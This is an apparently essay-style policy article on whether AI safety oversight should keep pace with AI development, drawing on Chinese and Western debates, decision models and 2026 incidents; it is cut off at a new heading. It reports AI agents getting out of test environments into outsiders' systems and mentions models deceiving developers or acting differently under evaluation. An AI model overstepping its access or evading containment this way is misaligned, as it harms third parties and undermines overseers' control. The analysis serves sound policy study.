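# "Development First, Governance Later": Whether AI Safety Oversight Should Keep Pace with AI Development

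## What "development first, governance later" means

"Development first, governance later" (先发展后治理) means letting a technology grow, then making or enforcing rules for it once its harms appear. AI companies would build and sell ever more capable systems while governments waited to see what went wrong. The opposing view is that safety checks should keep pace with the technology. People argue about this choice in most countries that build AI, but the phrase and the comparison behind it come from China.

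The phrase echoes "pollute first, clean up later" (先污染后治理), a common Chinese description of how the industrial countries grew rich before dealing with their pollution. Both phrases use the verb *zhili* (治理), which means to bring a river or a pollution problem under control, and also to govern. Economists gave the sequence academic support in the early 1990s, when Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that some air pollutants rise with national income and then fall once income passes a certain level. Chinese officials have mostly used the phrase as a warning. A 1973 rule already required factories to design, build and start up their pollution controls together with the plant itself. But local authorities often failed to enforce it, and the country largely took the path its leaders had warned against, which did serious harm to people's health. An official commitment to do two things at once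 is therefore weak evidence that they will happen together.

### Who uses the words

This order has open defenders in AI policy, though they call it by other names. An early, plain American statement of it is *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a 2017 paper by Adam Thierer and two co-authors that recommends "permissionless innovation" (The Living Library reposted the abstract). It argues that innovation should continue unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". A 2024 Chinese paper by Shen Peng (沈鹏), Gong Jin and Gong Chen, *欧盟与美国的人工智能治理模式比较与对中国的政策启示*, calls the American model "technology first" (技术先行) and the European one "ethics first", and advises China to give ethics and innovation equal weight.

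Chinese writers discussing AI in China tend to treat "development first, governance later" as a mistake to avoid. In *AI Governance Isn't Anti-Innovation; Global Cooperation Must Return* (2025), Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, rejects the view that AI is too young for governance because it underestimates the risks. Dazhong News wrote in *AI向前，安全必须先行* (2026) that nobody can wait for risks to appear and then repair the damage.

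Official Chinese texts also reject this order, at least on paper. *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the governance principles of a government-appointed expert committee, calls for finding and resolving risks promptly as AI advances, throughout a product's life, and for studying the dangers of more advanced systems beforehand. The foreign ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), the Global AI Governance Initiative, gives development and security equal weight. In September 2026, the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, published Gu Yekai's *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026), which takes up Xi Jinping's comparison of AI to a fast horse and argues that regulation should follow the horse wherever it runs, neither going missing nor overstepping. None of the three texts contains the phrase "development first, governance later", and it would be wrong to present it as Beijing's stated policy. The phrase also doesn't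 fit the companies described in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), which must build powerful systems quickly within existing guardrails.

People's descriptions of their own practice are a less reliable guide. Yin Qi, chief executive of the face-recognition company Megvii, spoke at a Shanghai conference covered by *Xinmin Weekly* (新民周刊, 2020). He said that when Megvii brought face recognition into finance five years earlier, it had no industry standards or laws to follow, so its logic was to "govern while developing" (边发展边治理). By 2020, with face scanning in every part of daily life, Yin said it was time to pay more attention to its social and legal problems, such as who holds the rights in a person's image. Megvii had set up its AI governance committee in July 2019, about four years after its move into finance, which looks much more like governing later than governing alongside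 development.

### Governance, regulation and oversight

Some of the disagreement comes from the breadth of the word "governance". In *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理*, Zhang Hui (张辉), Zeng Xiong and Liu Peng (2023) define AI governance as the joint work of government, society and market, through formal and informal arrangements, including the promotion of AI research, production and use. By that definition, a chip subsidy is governance, so no state that funds AI is leaving governance until later.

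Regulation is narrower than governance and consists of binding rules from a public authority, backed by penalties. Safety oversight means checking whether a particular system is dangerous and having the power to act on the answer. A state agency, an outside tester or the developer itself can do it. The debate about timing concerns regulation and safety oversight.

Either can apply at four stages of a model's life. During training, a rule can require developers to report very large training runs or run tests at set intervals. The second stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model for its own work before any customer sees it ("deployment" alone means putting a model to use). A rule that applies only once customers have access does not cover this stage. At public release, an authority can require tests or registration before a service opens. The last stage comes after harm,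 when courts award damages and regulators impose fines or order a product off the market.

That last stage may have limited effect. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, points to the difficulty of assigning responsibility after an AI accident and proposes setting safety thresholds in advance. Weng has in mind a "Chernobyl accident" of AI. Withdrawal is also limited, because a company can switch off a service it hosts but cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded its files.

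### Four positions on timing

The most permissive position is that AI needs no special rules, because ordinary law on fraud, negligence and privacy already covers it. The regulate-after-deployment view accepts that AI may need its own rules, but holds that binding ones should wait until real use shows which harms occur. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, describes this as treating a new AI product as innocent until proven guilty.

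Concurrent oversight means checks and rules that advance in step with capability, from training through release and use. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) of the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that thinking about ethics and safety has to take a step forward every time the technology does. He added that few of the companies rushing into large models had said how they would prevent the risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), a state research institute, makes much the same point in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), where it says a "safety core" has to sit inside the "flywheel" of development.

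Under the stricter precondition view, a developer may not take a step until someone has shown it to be safe. Protesters who marched past the London offices of AI companies in February 2026 wanted something close to this, a pause in development until legal safeguards and democratic controls exist, according to a caption in Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Some Trump administration officials wanted AI regulated "like an FDA drug", as the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) complained. The drug comparison is a little loose, because American drug law imposes its main requirements before human trials and before sale and leaves most laboratory work alone, while a precondition on training would stop a company much earlier.

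One person can hold different positions about different systems. Zeng, whose 2023 formula calls for concurrent development and governance, had also signed that year's open letter for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. He argued in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than sorry", that safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability.

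When regulation applies is also a separate question from how strict it is. Ling Bin (凌斌) and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, distinguish a paternal European model, an American night-watchman model and a "partner" model seen in both China and Britain. These categories describe how strict regulators are, but not when companies will face regulation. China and Britain share a category even though China has binding checks before release and Britain relies mostly on existing regulators.

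Take an invented company, Northlight, about to train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

| Position | Training | Internal deployment | Public release | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Ordinary law only | Ordinary law only | Northlight picks the date | Victims sue under existing law |
| Regulate after deployment | No binding AI rule | No binding AI rule | Northlight picks the date | Authorities study the harm and write a rule aimed at it |
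| Concurrent oversight | Tests at set points as capability grows | Access limits and monitoring that tighten with the test results | Safeguards to match what the tests found | Northlight reports the incident; testers revise the tests |
| Precondition view | No run until Northlight shows it can control the result | No use until a reviewer accepts the safety case | No release until a reviewer accepts a further case | Permission lapses until Northlight makes a new case |

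The bottom two rows, concurrent oversight and the precondition view, can look alike until a test result is unclear. Suppose that halfway through training, Northlight's model proves very good at breaking into computers, but tests of whether it stays within its instructions give mixed results. With no special rules, or with rules that wait for deployment, Northlight decides for itself how to proceed. Under concurrent oversight, Northlight continues training but lets fewer people access the model, tests it more, and perhaps releases it more narrowly. To halt the run, an overseer would have to find that it is dangerous. Under the precondition view, the run stops because nobody has shown that it is safe.

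### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The best-known argument in this area comes from the British scholar David Collingridge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that society can easily steer a technology while it is young, but knows too little about its effects then to justify any particular rule. By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". He attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies, businesses and habits adjust to the first technology, so changing it means changing them too. As an example of early ignorance, he cited a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

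In a BBC Chinese interview carried by 中欧国际工商学院's *人工智能大爆发后的监管命题*, Reinhard Scholl, a founder of the United Nations' AI for Good programme, said that traffic rules became necessary once the car existed and that AI follows the same logic. This can be read as a reason to let the invention come first, or equally as a reason to write rules now, since AI already exists. The same article notes that road accidents still kill more than a million people a year.

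Collingridge's dilemma leaves the choice just as open, and a crude sum shows why. Let *q* be the chance that a rule made today is wrong, and *m* the cost of a wrong rule, counting lost benefits and any harm it fails to stop. Let *d* be the harm to expect while the government waits, and *s* the extra cost of changing a technology that has become entrenched. If the later rule would be right, and a right rule made today would cost nothing extra, waiting is better when

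*q* × *m* > *d* + *s*

Collingridge claims that *q* is high early and *s* is high late, but he doesn't quantify either, and *m* and *d* are still open to argument. Two people can therefore accept the dilemma in full and disagree about whether to wait. Someone who thinks a bad rule would deprive the country of a generation of medicines will wait, but someone who thinks *d* includes irreversible harm, which no later rule or payment can undo, will not.

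How long an effect stays unknown also depends on the kind of effect. Tests can reveal some dangers before they do damage. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong Ting, 2026) cites an August 2026 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute listed 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, all of which took place in controlled evaluations and caused no known harm. Effects on jobs or schooling are harder to detect in a laboratory. The article from Fudan University suggests that the wider implications of something new may take about ten years to become visible, and recommends making laws quickly and in small steps. Collingridge similarly advised favoring choices whose errors people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

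The pacing problem is a different difficulty, although people often confuse the two. It is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues popularized the term in a 2011 book, and the Stimson Center's *AI Unleashed* (2023) applies it to AI, arguing that the technology advances exponentially while governance advances linearly at best. Even a perfectly informed legislature would have this problem. At a Beijing forum reported in 中国发展研究基金会's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), Xue described both difficulties. He said that each law needs rounds of argument before it can pass. He also said that companies do not know what worries the government most and the government does not know what the technology may do, which he called "common ignorance".

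Slow legislation can be a reason to start early, but it can also be a reason to wait, or to leave the detail to someone quicker, because a law that takes years to write may cover systems that nobody uses any more. Jiang Xiaojuan (江小涓, 2025), in *分布式AI治理*, starts from this pacing problem but does not conclude that the state should legislate sooner. She argues that regulators understand particular uses far less well than the people involved in them, and have much weaker incentives to govern than companies have to build. She would instead leave the detail to a network of communities that follow shared rules and verify compliance by technical means, with state power still needed for the most serious cases.

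### Early laws and late governance

Arguments on this subject sometimes confuse passing a law early with checking AI systems early. China wrote some of the world's first and most comprehensive rules for AI services, but the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang finds in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that recent ones offer the public little protection. She reads them largely as signals that inform and coordinate the industry, and so help it to grow. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but by the autumn of 2025 the European Commission had announced that it would revise the act before all of it had come into force (*How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). The resulting amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National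 Law Review, July 2026). A law passed early can therefore take effect late in the life of the systems it covers. Checks can also come before laws, as when a developer tests a model during training although no law requires it.

Deferring regulation should also not be confused with rejecting it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term but start building the ability now to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This requires strong institutions with flexible powers and access to the information they would need, which take work and money to build even while regulation is deferred. Winter and Bullock criticize the precautionary principle, the doctrine that uncertainty about a serious risk is itself a reason to restrict, because it gives lawmakers little idea of what to regulate.

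Without that work, governance may never come. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* summarizes research that gives one reason. The Chinese state strictly controls information but is friendly to the AI industry in most other respects, and it is the industry's policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator. Zhang concludes that the state lacks a strong commitment to regulate. As an investor, it stands to lose money when it imposes rules on the industry.

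## The argument against letting development outrun governance

The argument for early oversight doesn't depend on doubts about whether a government will ever act, and applies just as much to one that fully intends to regulate later. It has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI would be severe and irreversible.
2. They can arrive before any rule made in response to them.
3. Delay makes correction harder, because people come to depend on the systems, companies lobby to protect them, and developers publish model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which nobody can recall.
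4. Developers and governments can build useful checks now.

Oversight should therefore begin before the harm occurs. But the premises leave out the drawbacks of oversight, which can outweigh the benefits of even a useful check, so the argument also needs to estimate and compare the two.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The best-known academic version of the argument is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan and others. It warns that people may irreversibly lose control of AI systems that act on their own. Such a system might, for example, copy itself across servers around the world to avoid human intervention, so switching off any one machine would do little to stop it.

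The obvious objection is that nothing like this has happened. Money or a correction can largely repair most of the harm AI has done so far, such as wrongly refused loans or fraud. Some of the examples offered in reply are also weaker than they look. Weng argues that trading algorithms can destroy a trillion dollars of value almost at once, and that assigning blame afterwards cannot repair such a failure. But in the most famous crash of this kind, in May 2010, American share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

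The premise that some harms cannot be undone is easier to defend with smaller examples. Nobody can compensate the dead. Someone who has stored intercepted messages can read all of them once the encryption fails, and no later law will make them secret again. The premise requires only that some such harms exist, and they plainly do. That AI could cause the much larger catastrophe Bengio and his co-authors fear is still a forecast, and people who accept the premise can disagree enormously about how likely it is.

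### Harm before release

In 2026 several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser) got out of their test environments and into outsiders' computers. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models reached the internet, though OpenAI had meant to block their access, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems that the public could not yet use.

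Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. By the time it published, it had reached two of the organizations. Neither had noticed anything, and they learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic had looked. This is a problem for a policy of making rules once harms appear, because such a policy assumes that somebody will notice the harms.

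The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Google was the third leading developer to make such a disclosure in about two months.

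A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have missed the OpenAI research model and an internal test model involved in one of Anthropic's incidents. It would probably have done little about the other models either, because the developers were running them without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

The best reply to this evidence is Anthropic's own explanation of the incidents. Its testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. It adds that its newest model stopped once it recognized a target as real. If Anthropic is right, the remedy is more careful testing,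 which a company can arrange without a law. Anthropic does seem right about the cause, but that doesn't help an organization whose systems Claude entered, and an inspector can check a test set-up more easily than a model's goals. The explanation also fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI's models found their own way through a barrier that the company had put up on purpose.

The damage in all of these cases was small. Arnold and Llerena describe the loss at Hugging Face as limited, with no physical injury. The incidents show that AI can harm outsiders before release, but not whether severe or irreversible harm would come that early.

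Another objection to the second premise is that AI progress is predictable enough for lawmakers to see trouble coming. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports the claim about predictability. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a hard software engineering test would reach 87% in early 2026. Leading models scored about 80% at that point, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. The forecast was good, but lawmakers cannot learn from a forecast of test scores when an accident will happen. And if they can foresee a danger, they have less excuse for waiting until it arrives.

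Huawei's head of cybersecurity, Yang Xiaoning, told a Chinese cybersecurity conference in September 2026 that attackers now exploit a software flaw within 1.1 days of its disclosure, Dazhong News reported. No legislature acts that fast, and having passed a law early would not speed up the response unless that law had already given an agency the power to act.

Unreleased models have also produced dangerous knowledge without attacking anyone. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and are withholding the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards.

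This outcome depended on both companies recognizing what their models had found and handling it well. It can be read as a success for voluntary conduct, since the companies kept the discovery quiet and the government had time to respond. But a rule that applied only after harm would not have covered this case, because no harm had occurred. Official record-keeping already distinguishes between potential and actual harm. In July, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classed earlier findings by Claude as a "hazard", something that could plausibly lead to an incident, because nobody had yet suffered any damage.

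### The European inquiries

Europe already had a law for the most capable models when these incidents happened, so its experience is a fair test of whether early rules help. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission had to wait a year for full powers to enforce them (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). The Commission gained those powers on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

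The Commission began by asking more than 30 developers for information. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked developers of advanced models about outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, and could end in fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

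Whether the law covers these incidents is in dispute. The dispute centers on the act's exemption for research, testing and development on models that have not been placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026). The drafters seem not to have anticipated that a test could become a real-world one by accident.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and that lawyers disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply before then. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to the same gap in the act's article on duties for the riskiest models. The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until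 its retirement. It also told MLex that internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide this case by case.

Some lawyers tend to agree with the Commission. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the act needs updating if the exemption really is broad.

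*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post their code and models on public platforms may become liable under the act. Under the broad reading of the exemption, a doctoral student who uploads a small model could have legal duties that a company testing a far more dangerous model in private does not have.

American state laws tie reporting to harm more explicitly. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which Arnold and Llerena count four kinds. Three require actual harm, which in one case means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the episode also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face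 breach arguably falls outside all four. They rightly object that the fourth kind shouldn't require a judgment of how serious an incident was before anyone has to report it, because officials need the report to make that judgment.

Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese legal commentary on these events, sees some movement toward regulating models before release. Illinois lists development among the activities that trigger its rules, and California counts the computing power used to retrain a model, but the main disclosure duties in both states still begin at deployment.

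Europe's experience supports early oversight, because without the act the Commission could not have asked formal questions or threatened fines. But the act's obligations were triggered mainly by a model's release, which led to months of argument about jurisdiction over models that had already done some damage.

### Why correction gets harder

The claim that delay makes correction harder is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In April 2026 the security specialist Alex Stamos told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that these models would match the best closed models at finding software flaws in about six months, and that every ransomware criminal would then have the ability. The research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in its October 2026 analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind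 on cyber*. By autumn, then, downloadable models roughly matched the best closed models from spring. If a government had spent those months drafting a rule for the spring models, people could already have been running models with similar abilities on their own computers by the time it finished.

Developers can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities by holding models back. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because of its hacking ability (Digital Watch, *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, 2026). About 40 large technology firms got access first so they could fix their software. This gave defenders some time, but later that month Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group from a private online forum had reached the model through a system meant for outside vendors (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes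 unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*).

Dependence and lobbying work more slowly, as they did with leaded gasoline. American public-health scientists warned about it at a government conference in 1925. Officials asked for more study, and the industry funded most of that research over the following decades while carmakers built their engines around the fuel. The United States did not finish removing it from road vehicles until 1996, and the damage to children who had grown up breathing it was permanent.

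People who would rather wait can reasonably answer that rules become entrenched too. Large companies come to accept a regulation that keeps smaller rivals out, and officials defend the rules they administer. Companies can also still lobby against a law that was passed early. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and the EU later postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Delay may also help correction in some ways, since it gives regulators time to learn and safety research time to improve.

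So the third premise is too general. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, even if it often doesn't, and companies routinely replace ordinary business software. Published weights are the exception, so the case against delay is much stronger just before a developer publishes a powerful model than for AI as a whole.

### Checks that are possible now

Bengio and colleagues, who support the fourth premise, concede an objection to it. Current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and a model may behave differently when someone is evaluating it. Safety testing itself also went wrong in the 2026 incidents, so a rule that simply required more tests of hacking ability might have led to more break-ins.

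But the failures that Anthropic listed were mundane. Neither the company nor its testing partner had properly checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, and nobody was watching the logs as the tests ran. Checking internet access and monitoring logs require no theory of how models think. The premise holds for checks like these, for incident reports, and for access controls on weights. It doesn't yet hold for a test that would certify a frontier model as safe, and anyone who argues for early oversight by promising such a test is claiming too much.

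Rules written early also become outdated. Weng admits that a fixed safety threshold may be so cautious that it holds the technology back, or may stop protecting anyone when circumstances change, and proposes continual adjustment. Bengio and his co-authors suggest requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches a set level of capability and relax if progress slows. This is attractive because most of the burden arises only if the dangerous capability appears. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* makes a similar point about Europe, where the act created an office that can update the rules as well as enforce them.

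The European Commission's AI Office needs enough staff to use its powers. Before it gained its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is a small team to read replies from more than 30 developers, let alone test their models.

### When acting early pays

A simple model shows how the premises combine with cost. Let *p* be the probability that a type of AI system will cause serious harm unless someone restrains it. Let *G* be the extra damage if the government acts late instead of early, and *C* the cost of an early rule that turns out to be needless. Waiting costs *G* with probability *p*, and acting early costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*. A government that wants the lower expected loss should act early if

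*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose that *p* is 5%, *C* is 3 and *G* is 100, with *C* and *G* in the same unit. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 from waiting and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 from acting early, so the government should act early. If *G* is only 20, the expected loss from waiting falls to 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is less than 2.85, so the government should wait.

The break-even probability comes from setting the two sides equal. If *pG* = (1 − *p*)*C*, then *p*(*C* + *G*) = *C*, and so

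*p* = *C* / (*C* + *G*)

This is 3/103, or about 2.9%, in the first example and 3/23, or about 13%, in the second. Someone who thinks the harm is unlikely may still favor an early rule if its burden is small compared with the damage it would prevent. When Bengio and his co-authors write that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon, they are in effect claiming that *G* is many times *C*. They don't estimate either quantity, and no one else has estimated them well enough to settle the matter.

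In this model, the break-even probability falls towards zero as *G* grows, so a sufficiently frightening story could justify almost any rule. Weng goes further and wants designers to treat the worst case as certain. That sets *p* to 1, so the right-hand side becomes zero and every restriction passes. This is sensible advice for an engineer designing a backup system, but it can't help a government choose between rules. It also leaves out the possibility that *C* is large, or irreversible too, since people may die waiting for a medicine that an early rule delayed.

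The calculation also assumes that an early rule would prevent all of the extra damage. If it would prevent only a fraction, *G* must be multiplied by that fraction. In the first example, the case for acting early fails if the rule prevents less than 57% of the extra damage. A rule triggered by release would have prevented none of the damage at Hugging Face. The fraction would also be lower if rivals abroad kept developing AI.

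### Learning while waiting

The government will know more next year than it does now, which changes the result above, where it chooses once and learns nothing. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, works out the logic for a piece of land that someone could develop or preserve. Development is permanent, so only preserving the land keeps both choices open. If people will later learn more about what the land is worth in its natural state, preserving it now has additional value, because they can act on what they learn. A planner who goes only by today's average estimates will therefore develop too much land, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

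Economists use the term "option value" for the additional value a choice has because it is easier to reverse than the alternative. Supporters of early oversight usually assume that restraint is easier to reverse, but that depends on the case.

Waiting may yield a clear warning in time for a later rule to prevent the extra damage. If the probability of such a warning is *w*, the expected loss from waiting is *p*(1 − *w*)*G*. In the first example, a *w* of 50% reduces that loss from 5 to 2.5, which is below 2.85, so waiting becomes the better choice. In that example, waiting is better whenever *w* is above 43%.

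Now suppose the early rule is easy to repeal. If the government drops it after a year because the danger proved imaginary, the needless loss might be 1 instead of 3. In the second example, the expected loss from acting early then falls from 2.85 to 0.95, just below the expected loss of 1 from waiting, so the government should act early after all.

| Case, with *p* = 5% | Expected loss from waiting | Expected cost of acting early | Better choice |
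|---|---|---|---|
| Large extra damage (*G* = 100, *C* = 3) | 5.00 | 2.85 | Act early |
| Smaller extra damage (*G* = 20, *C* = 3) | 1.00 | 2.85 | Wait |
| Large extra damage, even chance of a timely warning | 2.50 | 2.85 | Wait |
| Smaller extra damage, rule easy to repeal (*C* = 1) | 1.00 | 0.95 | Act early, narrowly |

The 2026 record on how well warnings work in practice is not encouraging. According to Zhang Ying's commentary, OpenAI's staff noticed abnormal communications during testing in May and let training continue. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) noted that OpenAI later said in its own report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack. Soares adds that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of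 code. A warning is useful only if it reaches someone with the power and the will to act on it, so without enforced reporting duties, *w* is probably low.

Two complications favor waiting to regulate. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in a 2000 paper, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, that regulation also has irreversible costs, because companies cannot recover the money they spend on compliance if a rule is repealed. The second complication is that some facts about AI will emerge only when large numbers of people use it, whereas in Arrow and Fisher's model people learn the land's value whether or not anyone builds on it. If learning requires deployment, restraint preserves the option to deploy later but produces little information for deciding whether to do so. Tests and incident reports partly solve this problem because they produce information before release.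 They are also among the cheaper rules and are easy to repeal, so they are the best candidates for early action under this model. A ban on training would stop much of the learning and cost far more, so it is justified only if *p* or *G* is much higher.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm afterwards, can lower *p* by making developers more careful, but it can't repair irreversible harm.

### How far the pollution comparison goes

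Much of the argument's force comes from China's experience of "pollute first, clean up later", one of the few cases where the cost has been estimated. In *Cost of Pollution in China* (2007), the World Bank and China's environmental agency estimated that air and water pollution cost the country 362 billion yuan in 2003, or 2.68% of GDP. They valued the years of life lost to pollution by average output per person. When they instead used what Chinese people said they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, the estimate rose to 781 billion yuan, or 5.78% of GDP.

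The case for delay depends on whether controlling pollution sooner would have cost less than the damage it prevented, not on whether China could afford the damage in a year when its economy grew by about 10%. The World Bank's figures don't show this directly, because earlier controls would have removed only part of the damage. They are best read as an upper limit on what the delay cost China in that one year.

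China's later cleanup did work, at least for the air. The country adopted a national plan for cleaner air in 2013, and Beijing's average concentration of fine particles fell from 89.5 micrograms per cubic meter that year to 30.5 in 2024. The 2019 paper *Drivers of Improved PM2.5 Air Quality in China from 2013 to 2017*, by Qiang Zhang and colleagues, found that the average Chinese person's exposure fell by about a third between 2013 and 2017, from 61.8 to 42.0 micrograms per cubic meter. It attributed most of the fall to deliberate measures, such as stricter emission standards for power plants and heavy industry, better industrial boilers and cleaner household fuel.

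China's pollution cleanup came too late for many people. In 2017, Avraham Ebenstein and colleagues published a study of a policy that had long provided coal-fired winter heating north of the Huai River but not south of it. They found that particle pollution was 46% higher just north of the river and that people there lived about 3.1 years less. Soil has recovered more slowly than air. A national survey the government published in 2014 found that 16.1% of soil samples exceeded pollution limits, often because of heavy metals, which can stay in the ground for generations.

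Pollution was therefore only partly reversible, and the worst AI harms might not be reversible at all, so on this point the comparison understates the case for acting early. But Chinese officials also had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because they knew what caused the damage. Britain had passed a clean air law in 1956, four years after London's smog killed thousands of people. By the time China became serious about enforcement, it could buy filters and copy standards that other countries had already tried. Governments don't yet have equivalent tools for a model that pursues the wrong goal.

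This second difference weakens the case for early rules. When regulators don't know the cause of a harm, an early rule is more likely to miss it, so it prevents a smaller share of the damage for the same cost. The comparison works best for AI harms that build up gradually from causes people already understand, such as voice-cloning fraud. It is a much weaker guide to loss of control, where both the potential damage and the chance of writing the wrong rule are greater.

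## The argument for regulating after deployment

People who favor regulating after deployment worry that early legislation might get the rules wrong. They argue that nobody knows what a general-purpose technology will do until the public uses it, so a legislature that acts before then has to guess. They add that early rules keep useful products from people who need them and are harder on small companies than large ones, and that courts already punish companies for the harm they cause.

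The best-known advocate of this view is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* (2025), he argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when inventors don't need approval before they create something. In his essay *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he treats the issue as a choice of legal default, though he accepts that many hybrids lie between the extremes. The default decides whether developers must show that a product is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous. Evidence about new AI systems is scarce, so the side that has to produce it will usually lose.

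Thierer wants experiments to go ahead while targeted laws deal with particular abuses. He makes an exception for a technology that poses a concrete, near-term threat, according to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. The exception may cover more than he intends. AI agents broke into outsiders' computers during tests in 2026, which is a concrete threat, so someone could accept his default and still support a rule on how companies contain their tests. The exception doesn't cover a danger that might be enormous but is neither concrete nor near.

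### Learning from use

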